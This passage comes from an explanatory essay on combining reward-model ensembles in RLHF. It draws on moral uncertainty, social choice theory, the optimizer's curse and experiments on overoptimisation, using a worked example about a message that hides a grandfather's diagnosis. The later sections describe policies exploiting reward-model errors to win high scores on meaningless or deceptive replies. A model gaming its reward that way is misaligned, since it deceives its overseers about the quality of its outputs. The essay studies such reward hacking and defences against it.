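The models might also have learned from three different groups of people. Suppose the model that gives −2 learned from people who have been in the grandfather's position, who make up 10% of the raters, while the models that give 9 and 8 learned from groups that make up 60% and 30%. Weighted by group size, A averages 7.6 and B 5.0. The small group loses here and will lose on every similar prompt. Its members could reasonably object that patients should have more say than relatives about whether a diagnosis is hidden from the patient. Measuring each group's preferences more accurately wouldn't address this objection.

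### Values, uncertainty and people's views

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Their example is a social media moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Value aggregation weighs the child's dignity against the importance of the historical record. Uncertainty aggregation averages over unknowns, including facts, such as who will see the post, and which moral view is correct. Social aggregation combines the preferences of people who disagree.

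Aggregating values and combining estimates of a single quantity call for different rules. One of Baum and Slavkovik's conditions for value aggregation is that adding a morally neutral consideration must not change the total, which a sum satisfies. A rule for combining estimates should not meet this condition, because if two models estimate a response's quality at 8 and a third estimates it at 0, the third estimate is some reason to think that 8 is too high.

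The cautious rules can violate this condition. Suppose 0 means neutral, and a developer adds a fourth member that scores A, B and C at 0 and so has no bearing on the choice. The mean still picks A, since every average shrinks in the same proportion. The variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.25$ switches from B to C, which now scores 1.83 to B's 1.75. The worst-case rule, which had picked C, now has B and C tied at 0.

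Baum and Slavkovik mainly argue that developers can't avoid moral theory by letting people decide. In their view, social aggregation "merely relocates" the moral choices, because someone still has to settle who counts, how to measure their views and which procedure to use. Here they disagree with Conitzer and colleagues, who want social choice theory to guide AI alignment.

The grandfather example partly supports their claim. Suppose the three sets of scores are the views of three equal groups. A majority vote picks A, the worst-case rule picks C, and the Nash product, with each group's lowest score as the disagreement point, picks B. The groups' opinions are the same each time, so whoever chooses the procedure determines the message. But "merely" is too strong. If the policy also writes a reply that insults the grandfather, and every group ranks it last, all three procedures reject it. The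 procedure matters only for contested responses. People can also agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour, which is harder once they are arguing about A. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to justify these choices openly, not to abandon social aggregation.

They also question whether a procedure should always ignore who holds which view. For example, someone might get more say over lunch on their birthday. Someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block it, whatever other users think. The economist Amartya Sen used the term "liberalism" for the second idea, that some decisions belong to particular individuals. If the decision about what the grandfather learns about his own health belongs to him, the developer should look for evidence of what he would want, regardless of the relative sizes of the three groups.

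### Whether moral doubt should affect action

Some philosophers think that uncertainty about morality, unlike uncertainty about facts, is irrelevant to what a person should do. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) contrasts two cases. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at a shooting range, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, but he has heard speeches claiming that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that this view is right. If moral risk mattered in the same way as factual risk, and the view treated the wrong as serious enough, Bob would have to break his promise. Harman holds that Bob should teach her, because he knows the relevant facts and the view is false.

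Harman's main argument is that if people's moral beliefs determined what they should do, those who acted on a false moral view they were sure of would be blameless, which Harman denies. Brian Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral caution, arguing that a good person cares about people and animals, and that caring about doing right as such is a kind of fetish. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argues that we need a theory of how to act under factual uncertainty because some facts are inaccessible to us, whereas moral truths are accessible in principle.

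Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, defends the opposite view with a case about a ruler who is evenly split between a theory that values pleasure and one that values human excellence. A Spartan regime would score 100 for excellence and 0 for pleasure, a life inside pleasure machines would score 0 for excellence and 100 for pleasure, and a free society would score 95 on both. Almost anyone would choose the free society, although the ruler is certain that one of the other two is better. Telling the ruler to pick the best plan would be useless, since the ruler doesn't know which one it is.

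Tarsney replies to Harman that judgements of blame and of rationality can differ, and that repugnant examples distort them. In a less repugnant example from the philosopher Samuel Kerstein, a colonel expects to reveal under torture where several persecuted families are hiding. She concludes, through what we may suppose is a subtle mistake, that Kantian ethics permits her to kill herself to protect them, and she does. It is hard to call her irrational. Against Weatherson, Tarsney cites Andrew Sepielli's point that a diner can avoid steak out of concern for the cow's suffering while unsure whether that suffering matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Abelard Podgorski's argument that when a person's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, ignoring the moral ones can lead to an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

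On Harman's view, a developer should set the weight on honesty by how bad deception actually is, not by how confident anyone is about that. Averaging over random seeds would still make sense, because it deals with error. Harman also lets moral opinions count as evidence about facts. In another case, Betsy doesn't know what a button does, but an adviser with sound moral views thinks there is a 10% chance that pressing it is gravely wrong, so she should leave it alone. Similarly, a score of −2 from an honesty model could give a developer evidence that the message contains a false statement.

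Tarsney has the better case for ensembles. Harman's argument is about whom to blame and Weatherson's is about motives, and neither gives a way to set a weight. A developer who doesn't know how bad deception is can't follow the instruction to use the true value. As Tarsney points out, people in that position must either act on their best guess, which amounts to My Favourite Theory, or choose without guidance.

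### A different kind of uncertainty

One can accept that moral uncertainty matters and still doubt that it calls for the same rule as factual uncertainty. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, points out that treating the two alike can lead to an infinite regress. Suppose someone is sure that both kinds call for the same treatment, but unsure whether to be averse to risk about facts. They must then also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, which is a further moral uncertainty and raises the same question again.

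The philosopher Luca Zanetti answers the argument about Sophie, who couldn't tell whether her doubts about eating chicken were moral or factual. Zanetti argues that a person torn between two moral theories must know the content of both, and so should be able to tell how much of the doubt is moral. A developer is in a better position than Sophie, because they can find out how much of a disagreement is error by retraining with new seeds and collecting more ratings. The worry that nobody can tell the two kinds of doubt apart therefore gives little reason to use one rule for both.

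Zanetti compares moral uncertainty with uncertainty about scientific models. Someone may be neutral about ordinary risks but reluctant to rely on a single model. Faced with a moral choice, this person would put the theories on a common scale in several ways and look for an option that does well under all of them. Zanetti's examples of scaling methods include Lockhart's, which gives every theory the same range, and the one MacAskill and colleagues prefer, which gives every theory the same variance. The table shows both methods applied to the grandfather example, with and without D, the insulting reply that every member ranks last.

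| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range, without D | **0.67** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Equal range, with D | 0.72 | 0.89 | **0.92** |
| Equal variance, without D | **0.41** | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| Equal variance, with D | 0.23 | 0.62 | **0.69** |

A and C each come first twice and last of the three twice. B always comes second, and when D is present, B is within 0.07 of the winner. A developer who didn't trust any single method would have good reason to choose B.

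### What the weights stand for

Credences over rival theories sum to 1 because only one can be true. Equal weights on five reward models trained from different seeds don't mean that each has a one-in-five chance of being right, since probably none of them is exactly right. Adding a sixth model lowers each weight from 1/5 to 1/6, even though nobody has become less confident in the original five.

When the members score comfort, the user's wishes and honesty, weighting them equally involves a moral assumption that a point of honesty is worth exactly as much as a point of comfort. These weights aren't credences. Someone who became certain of utilitarianism would have to drop their credence in Kantian ethics to 0, but someone who became certain that honesty matters could still think that comfort matters just as much as before.

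This matters when a developer copies a member. Adding an exact copy of the honesty model, which changed the mean's choice from A to B, also changes the variance penalty's choice. The table lists the scores of A, B and C in that order.

| Rule | Three members | With a second honesty model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | **5**, 4, 3 | 3.25, **3.5**, 3 |
| Mean minus 0.25 × variance | −1.17, **3.33**, 3 | −3.67, 2.81, **3** |
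| Worst case | −2, 2, **3** | −2, 2, **3** |

Only the worst-case rule is unaffected. This is the problem of counting theories again, and for reward models the answer depends on what the members represent. An exact copy of an estimate adds no evidence, and an exact copy of a value adds no new consideration, so in both cases the copies should share one weight. But two people who hold the same view are still two people, and a fair procedure would normally count both. (Social choice theorists also ask for "independence of clones", but that condition concerns near-copies of the options.)

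A developer can separate error from moral conflict by training several models for each value from different seeds, then averaging the scores within each value before combining the values. If three honesty models score A at −2.2, −2 and −1.8, the objection to A is reliable unless all three share a flaw. If they score it at 6, −5 and −7, the average is still −2, but the developer should collect more ratings before treating it as an objection. Applying the worst-case rule to all the models at once would return the lowest score, whether it came from an unlucky seed or a real moral objection.

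### Credences that depend on the circumstances

Szabo and Modgil set each theory's initial credence to the share of a population that endorses it, then adjust the credence to the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many people will need if a military blockade continues. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence for saving the insulin by 0.1 and rescale. For that action, utilitarianism ends up with 0.13 and deontology with 0.87, while the credences for saving the patient don't change.

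They would adjust rule-based theories too. A rule against vehicles in a park deserves less weight when an ambulance needs to get in, because whoever wrote the rule didn't foresee the emergency.

A theory's share of supporters is not the probability that it is true, since a majority can be wrong. The share of supporters suits an ensemble whose members represent groups of people better than one whose members represent rival theories.

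The adjustment can also make an action lose to one that every theory ranks lower, which violates the Pareto condition. In a second version of the robot example, one form of utilitarianism scores saving the insulin at 1 and saving the patient at 0, and another scores them at 4 and 3. The second form evaluates saving the patient with a simple rule that needs no forecast, so its credence for that action rises from 0.4 to 0.87. Saving the patient then wins by 2.61 to 2.2.

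Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a case of Simpson's paradox, which they illustrate with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted them at a lower rate, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to enter. The comparison seems to count against their defense, because anyone asking whether the departments treated women fairly should look at the rates within departments. By the same reasoning, the robot should look at how the two actions rank under each theory, and saving the insulin ranks higher under both.

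The trouble arises because the adjustment changes a moral weight to account for uncertainty about facts. A developer could instead estimate the probability that the blockade will continue and include it in the utilitarian score for the insulin. Weights can still safely vary from prompt to prompt as long as all responses to the same prompt get the same weights, because a response that every member prefers will then always win. For example, a developer could give an honesty model less weight on medical questions if it is unreliable there. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to adjust credences in the way they describe.

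### The ensembles that the philosophy fits

The philosophy of moral uncertainty fits ensembles whose members encode different values, provided the developer doesn't know how much each value counts. A developer who is certain that comfort, the user's wishes and honesty all matter, and certain how much, has no moral uncertainty and only has to add up the scores.

Suppose a developer is evenly split between two moral views. The lenient view gives honesty a weight of 0.3, the strict view gives it 0.7, and each divides the remainder equally between the other two values.

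| Response | Lenient view | Strict view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hides the diagnosis | **5.35** | 1.15 | 3.25 |
| B: omits it, says nothing false | 4.10 | 2.90 | **3.50** |
| C: general advice only | 3.00 | **3.00** | 3.00 |

B has the highest expected choiceworthiness even though neither view ranks it first, as with the free society in Tarsney's example. The rival moral theories are the two sets of weights, and the reward models provide the considerations that count in both. Improving the honesty model would change the scores, while a good argument about deception would change the credences in the two theories.

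The two views still need a common scale. The table makes each view's weights sum to 1, so a point of comfort is worth less on the strict view than on the lenient one. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another approach, which finds something both views value and assumes it is worth the same on each. Treating comfort this way multiplies all the strict view's scores by 2.33. A then wins only if the developer has more than 77% credence in the lenient view, compared with 58% on the table's scale.

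## Whether the rule applies to each response or to the whole policy

Philosophers usually state their rules for one choice among known options. Training shapes a policy's answers to millions of prompts, so a developer can apply a rule to each response separately or to each member's average score over all the responses. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and two members score two possible responses to each.

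| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 and 10 | 3 and 3 |

The worst-case rule, applied to each response, scores X at 0 and Y at 3 on both prompts. It therefore picks Y twice, and each member averages 3. Picking X twice would give each member an average of 5, so both members rank the rule's policy lower. This is the same problem as in the earlier coin-toss example, with two prompts in place of heads and tails.

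The mean rule avoids the problem because the order of averaging makes no difference. X beats Y by 5 to 3 on each prompt and over both. The variance penalty leads to the same mistake if $\lambda$ is large enough. X's scores have a variance of 25 on each prompt, so its penalised score is $5 - 25\lambda$, which falls below Y's 3 once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.08 (or 0.04, if the variance is computed by dividing by $k-1$). The entropic rule switches to Y when $\beta$ drops below about 5.55. If the developer instead applies these rules to each member's average over the two prompts, choosing X both times wins at every setting, because the members' averages are equal and there is no disagreement to penalise.

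For the minimum, the loss always goes in the same direction. Over $N$ prompts $x$, with $R_i(x)$ for member $i$'s score of the policy's response,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_i R_i(x) \;\le\; \min_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_x R_i(x).$$

The two sides are equal only if the same member has the lowest score on every prompt. More generally, Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and a linearity condition must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum. Linearity means, roughly, that choosing before we know which problem we face gives the same result as choosing afterwards. So anyone who wants a rule that gives the same result whether it is applied to each response or to the whole policy has to accept a weighted mean.

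### Who can live on averages

Whether Y twice is a mistake depends on who receives the responses. In *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), Mertens, Alegre and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company can judge a policy by its average speed and power use, but the patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average across patients. In reinforcement learning with several rewards, the company's approach is called scalarised expected returns and the patient's is called expected scalarised returns. The two agree if the formula for combining rewards is a weighted sum and can disagree otherwise.

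A chatbot's developer is in the position of the company, and its users are often in the position of the patient. A person who sends both prompts might be content with 10 on one and 0 on the other. But if the first member represents people who only ever send prompt 2, those people get 0, and the member's average of 5 includes a 10 that none of them will see. *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design* (2020) draws this distinction for a designer who offers products to several groups of consumers. Fairness on average suits a designer who decides repeatedly and can vary the offer, but any particular offer may still be unfair.

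Averaging scores across the whole policy can also hide a serious wrong. Suppose the policy has answered 99 other prompts with average scores of 6 for comfort, 6 for the user's wishes and 8 for honesty, and the grandfather's message is the hundredth. With A, the deceptive message, the lowest of the three averages is 6.02. With B, which leaves out the diagnosis, it is 5.98, and with C, the general advice, it is 5.97. The worst-case rule therefore picks A for the whole policy, though it picked C for the single response. High honesty scores in the other conversations keep the honesty average above the other two despite A's deception, but they don't help the grandfather.

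If the members differ only by random seed, there is another reason to apply the minimum to each response. Scores of 10 and 0 for X then mean that at least one member is wrong by 5 points or more. Averaging each member's scores first would weaken the rule's protection against overrated responses, because a member's overestimates on some prompts could offset its low scores on others. Choosing Y twice is clearly a mistake only if all the scores are correct and gains on one prompt can compensate for losses on the other.

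A developer can apply rules both to each response and to the whole policy. Mertens and colleagues describe three employees who share three tasks involving toxic substances. Harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled employee receives about 17.5 a day from the worst task, which is fairly safe on any one day but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Giving the task to the next most skilled employee spreads the monthly dose but exposes that person to about 28 in a day. A responsible employer has to consider both daily and monthly doses. Similarly, a developer could veto individual deceptive responses and also check each group's average over the whole policy.

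### Small worlds and traded votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem of choosing a level with the example of Jenny, who does much better by both her moral theories if she bargains over her two decisions together rather than separately. They use two terms from decision theory: a "small world" describes one decision, and a "grand world" includes everything the decision might bear on. Nobody can work with the grandest world in practice, so a usable rule should give much the same answer however we divide up our decisions, a requirement that Nash bargaining fails.

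The two prompts also show that the result depends on whether the rule is applied to each prompt or to both together. Suppose both members would get 0 if they failed to agree. On either prompt alone, the product of gains is 0 for X and 9 for Y, so the rule picks Y both times. Over both prompts together, choosing X twice gives each member an average of 5, for a product of $5 \times 5 = 25$, while choosing Y twice still gives 9. Allowing lotteries on each prompt helps only a little. The lottery with the largest product gives X a probability of 2/7, which leaves each member with an average of about 3.6 over the two prompts.

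A trade makes X twice possible. The first member gives up 3 points on prompt 2 and gains 7 on prompt 1, and the second member does the reverse. Delegates in a moral parliament could make this deal by trading votes, but only if both prompts are on the agenda at once, because delegates who meet separately for each prompt have nothing to trade.

Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer at either level if the theories treat the decisions as separable. This condition can fail for a chatbot. A reply that slightly favours one candidate in an election may do little harm once but could change the result if ten million voters receive it. A member that scores one reply at a time can't account for this, so even the mean rule would need a score for the whole policy.

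Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss a defence of tossing a coin between two charities instead of splitting a donation. The defence is that if everyone in the same position tossed a coin, the money would end up split anyway. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The reply has less force against a developer, because a single policy produces every response. A policy that sends A half the time does split the outcomes, although each grandfather still gets only one message.

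### MaxMin-RLHF and its successors

The best-known method that applies a minimum to the whole policy comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Its members represent groups of people. To find the groups, the method repeatedly assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on its raters. The policy then maximises

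$$\min_u \, \mathbb{E}\left[R_u(x,y)\right] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the expectation for group $u$ covers all the prompts and the policy's responses to them. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places this objective in a wider family of rules that combine members' expected rewards.

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average and trains on that group's reward alone. In the example with two prompts, when the first member is behind, training pushes towards X on prompt 1 with a strength of 7 and away from X on prompt 2 with a strength of 3. When the second member is behind, the two prompts swap roles. Over two small steps, the net push is 4 towards X on each prompt, so the policy ends up choosing X on both.

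Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with conflicting tastes. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. They then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and compared its answers with those of the original model. The model trained with the single reward model on the ten-to-one data won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers.

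The method needs a reward model for every group, and *MPO* (2025) criticises it for needing a lot of computation and being unstable in training. Small groups also provide little data, so in *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) use a layer that learns from everyone's choices, followed by a small separate output for each group. They tested it with artificial groups on three tasks: continuing film reviews, solving school mathematics problems and writing a single reply in a dialogue. The table shows the minority's average score, from 0 to 1, on the first two tasks.

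| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF was ahead when the minority was 15% or 20%. Its scores there rise and fall without a clear pattern, so some of the differences may be due to variation between training runs.

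*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing choice of group with weights. It keeps a running average of each group's reward, between 0 and 1, and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The combined reward for each response is roughly a weighted mean, so the method scores responses individually, but the weights depend on the policy's past performance.

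The experiments used models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, trained to predict how different countries or American demographic groups answer survey questions. APPA raised the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most settings it had a higher overall average than taking the minimum. With the smallest model, however, taking the minimum gave a higher average on one of the American tasks (0.823 against 0.780). On a ranking task with a larger model, taking the minimum gave the worst-served group a slightly higher score than APPA did (0.294 against 0.285), but a considerably lower average (0.434 against 0.499). The questions were all multiple choice, and the answers treated as correct were a model's predictions of how each group would respond.

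### Merging in training or keeping the members

All these methods train one policy and then discard the reward models. The finished chatbot takes little compute to run, because it writes one reply without any need to score it. This approach also works for models that people download and run themselves. The drawback is that merging the scores into one number hides disagreement between the reward models. Under the mean rule, scores of 10 and 0 have the same effect on training as scores of 5 and 5, so the policy doesn't learn which cases were contested.

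Merging can happen even earlier, when one reward model learns from everyone's choices. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this disadvantages minorities from the start, and that fixes after deployment don't address the cause. Its evidence comes from controlled preference data with fixed groups.

A developer could instead keep the reward models running at deployment and have them compare the leading drafts. Draft A scores 3 points higher than draft B on comfort and 4 points higher on the user's wishes, but 4 points lower on honesty. Comparing these differences cancels any arbitrary constant in a model's scores. When the models disagree this much, the chatbot could ask the user a question, hand the case to a person or call a stronger judge.

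A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to change the response. Suppose that on prompt 1 only one of the two members' concerns applies, each equally likely, and the user knows which. Without asking, the best choice is X, which averages 5 points. If the chatbot asks, it can choose X for 10 points or Y for 3, depending on the answer, for an average of 6.5. It should ask if the delay and annoyance lower the score by less than 1.5 points. A policy trained on a merged score could also learn to ask questions, but only if the members give a question a high score before the user answers it.

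Keeping the members also has drawbacks. Scoring 16 drafts with three members takes 48 runs of a reward model for every reply, on top of writing the drafts. False alarms also add up across members, as mistaken low scores do under the worst-case rule, and a chatbot that asked a question at every false alarm would be tiresome.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested selective referral in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, but during training and with one model's uncertainty instead of an ensemble's disagreement. Their model compares two responses and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. Pairs beyond a threshold distance go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The table shows results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

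| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | **89.2%** | 87.5% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | **90.6%** | 88.2% | 540 s |
| 42.5% | **91.6%** | 89.1% | 609 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge achieved most of the possible gain in a little over half the time. The effect on a chatbot trained this way was smaller. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge saw 18.3% of the pairs, and 28.5% when it saw a similar number of pairs chosen at random.

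Xu and colleagues refer only cases where the uncertainty comes from limited training data, because they expect a judge to add little where human preferences are divided. This limits the method's use in moral conflicts. A stronger judge may find that an honesty model has misread a message, but if comfort and honesty really conflict, the judge's verdict is just another moral opinion. Referral also depends on detecting when a model is uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that AI judges that are cheap to run seek further guidance when they need it, but warns that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably.

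A chatbot can also respond to disagreement without referring it to anyone. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. Overton pluralism requires a reply to set out the range of reasonable views, steerable pluralism requires the model to be able to adopt a particular view on request, and distributional pluralism requires its answers to match the distribution of views in a population. Distributional pluralism is a property of the whole policy, so a user can't tell from one answer whether it holds.

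If asked which value matters most in the message to the grandfather, the user would probably just repeat the original request. The message would deceive the grandfather, not the user, so it would be better to ask whether he has ever said that he would want to know.

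## What happens when a policy is optimised against each rule

The grandfather example compares three fixed responses, but in training a policy writes many thousands of responses and moves towards the highest-scoring ones, which are disproportionately likely to be overrated by the reward models. So even a developer who isn't averse to moral risk may want a cautious rule, to get a better estimate of how good a response is.

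### Why the highest score disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option with the highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 worse than estimated. With 16 such options the expected shortfall is about 1.8, and with 12,500 about 3.9.

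The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring values are 1 apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time and the expected shortfall is 0.54. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

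An inflated estimate doesn't imply a bad choice, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post on statistics, points out. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best bet. But if some are noisier than others, it may not be. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest case, suppose that responses to a prompt have an average quality of $m$ with a variance of $s^2$, and that a score $x$ has an error variance of $v$. The corrected score is

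$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v}\,(x - m).$$

If $m = 3$ and $s^2 = 4$, a response that scores 9 with an error variance of 12 gets a corrected score of 4.5, and one that scores 6 with an error variance of 1 gets 5.4. The second response is the better choice even without risk aversion, because 5.4 is the higher expected value.

If disagreement among the members is a sign of error, this is a reason to lower the scores of contested responses. But the correction raises below-average scores, whereas a variance penalty would lower them further. For example, a score of 1 with an error variance of 12 becomes 2.5. This difference hardly matters in best-of-n, where the winner usually scores well above average. However, the size of the correction also depends on how far the score is from the average, so no single value of $\lambda$ can reproduce it.

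### When more search lowers quality

The optimiser's curse does not by itself cause overoptimisation, in which true quality falls. Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 above average, with half of that coming from higher quality and half from error. The best-scoring of 12,500 scores about 5.5 above average, split the same way. Searching through more responses therefore widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still rises.

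Quality can fall if a few responses are wildly overrated. Suppose the faulty honesty model gives a meaningless reply a score of 1000, and one response in 1,000 is that reply. A sample of 16 responses contains it 1.6% of the time, a sample of 1,000 contains it 63% of the time, and a sample of 12,500 almost always does. The reply wins under the mean rule whenever it is present, but under the worst-case rule only if every member overrates it. Reinforcement learning increases the risk, because rewarding such replies makes the policy produce them more often.

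A cautious rule also changes which errors the search exploits. Suppose each of the three members in the grandfather example makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the policy writes many drafts of A (the deceptive message), B (a message that leaves out the diagnosis) and C (general advice). The table compares the scores without errors to the score that one draft in 1,000 exceeds.

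| Response | Mean, no errors | Mean, top 0.1% of drafts | Lowest score, no errors | Lowest score, top 0.1% of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **5** | **8.6** | −2 | 4.2 |
| B | 4 | 7.6 | 2 | **6.2** |
| C | 3 | 6.6 | **3** | 5.6 |

Under the mean rule, search adds 3.6 points to every response, so A still wins. Under the worst-case rule, B overtakes C. All three of C's scores are 3, so a draft of C needs three errors in its favour at once to raise its minimum. A draft of A needs little more than one large error from the honesty model, and A's minimum rises by 6.2 points.

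Under the worst-case rule, a policy therefore gains the most from errors that raise the lowest score, which for a deceptive message comes from the honesty model. Other members' scores may reveal such an error if they all estimate the same quality, but not if each member scores a different value, because then no other member measures honesty. This is another reason to train several models for each value.

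### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in chatbot training. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and the ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, they randomly flipped 25% of the larger model's choices to imitate how often people disagree.

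The best-of-n experiments drew up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts. With 44-million-parameter reward models and no flipped choices, the mean, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty all avoided overoptimisation and raised the final true score by about 30% compared with a single reward model. With flipped choices, the gain was about 75%, but the mean overoptimised, while the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not.

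In reinforcement learning, where the policy trained for 3,000 steps, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which penalises drift from the starting model. A weight of $\tau = 0.01$ was enough and did not noticeably lower quality. With a single reward model trained on the flipped choices, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered the final quality considerably. The mean rule did best with a weight of 0.1 on the same data.

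Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed as the policy trained. With flipped choices, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained on the mean minus a variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that some reward models overrated and others did not.

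Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, one for each pairing of five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy. The table gives results for ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds, using best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for an assistant's replies.

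| Task and size of members | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | **73.1%** | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | **90.0%** | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | **75.2%** | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | **81.6%** | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

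Every ensemble beat the single model. The minimum came last among the ensemble rules in three of the four rows, though never by much. The choice of ensemble members could matter more than the choice of rule. For summaries with the largest models, the mean of an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds won 87.3% of the time, 2.7 points less than the mean of the more varied ensemble.

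In reinforcement learning, policies sometimes overoptimised against even the varied ensembles. On the assistant task with the smallest members, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the weight on the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, letting the policy drift further. The judged reward fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of the fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of the pretraining ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation did not consistently protect the policy at the lower weight. It raised the fine-tuning ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

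### Why the two experiments disagree about the minimum

One likely reason is that the experiments applied different amounts of optimisation. Best-of-12,500 sampling shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of up to 8.4, compared with up to 3.2 for best-of-64. Rare overrated responses would turn up far more often with best-of-12,500, and taking the minimum helps most against those.

Noise in the training data may also matter. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the mean failed only after they had flipped a quarter of the choices in that data. Their main results also came from ensemble members with 44 million parameters, a fifth the size of Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest. The one row in which the minimum beat the mean likewise involves the smallest models, for which Eisenstein and colleagues suggest high variance may be a bigger problem.

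When errors are ordinary, the minimum is simply a worse estimator. If five members make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average has an error with a standard deviation of 0.45, while their minimum varies with a standard deviation of 0.67. The minimum is worth this cost if single members sometimes make huge overestimates and the search is intense enough to find them. (The arbitrary constants in pairwise-trained scores can't explain the poor showing of the minimum, because Eisenstein and colleagues' training method controlled for them.)

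These are explanations after the fact, since neither experiment varied all the factors. Both also used models that are tiny by current standards.

### Errors that all the members share

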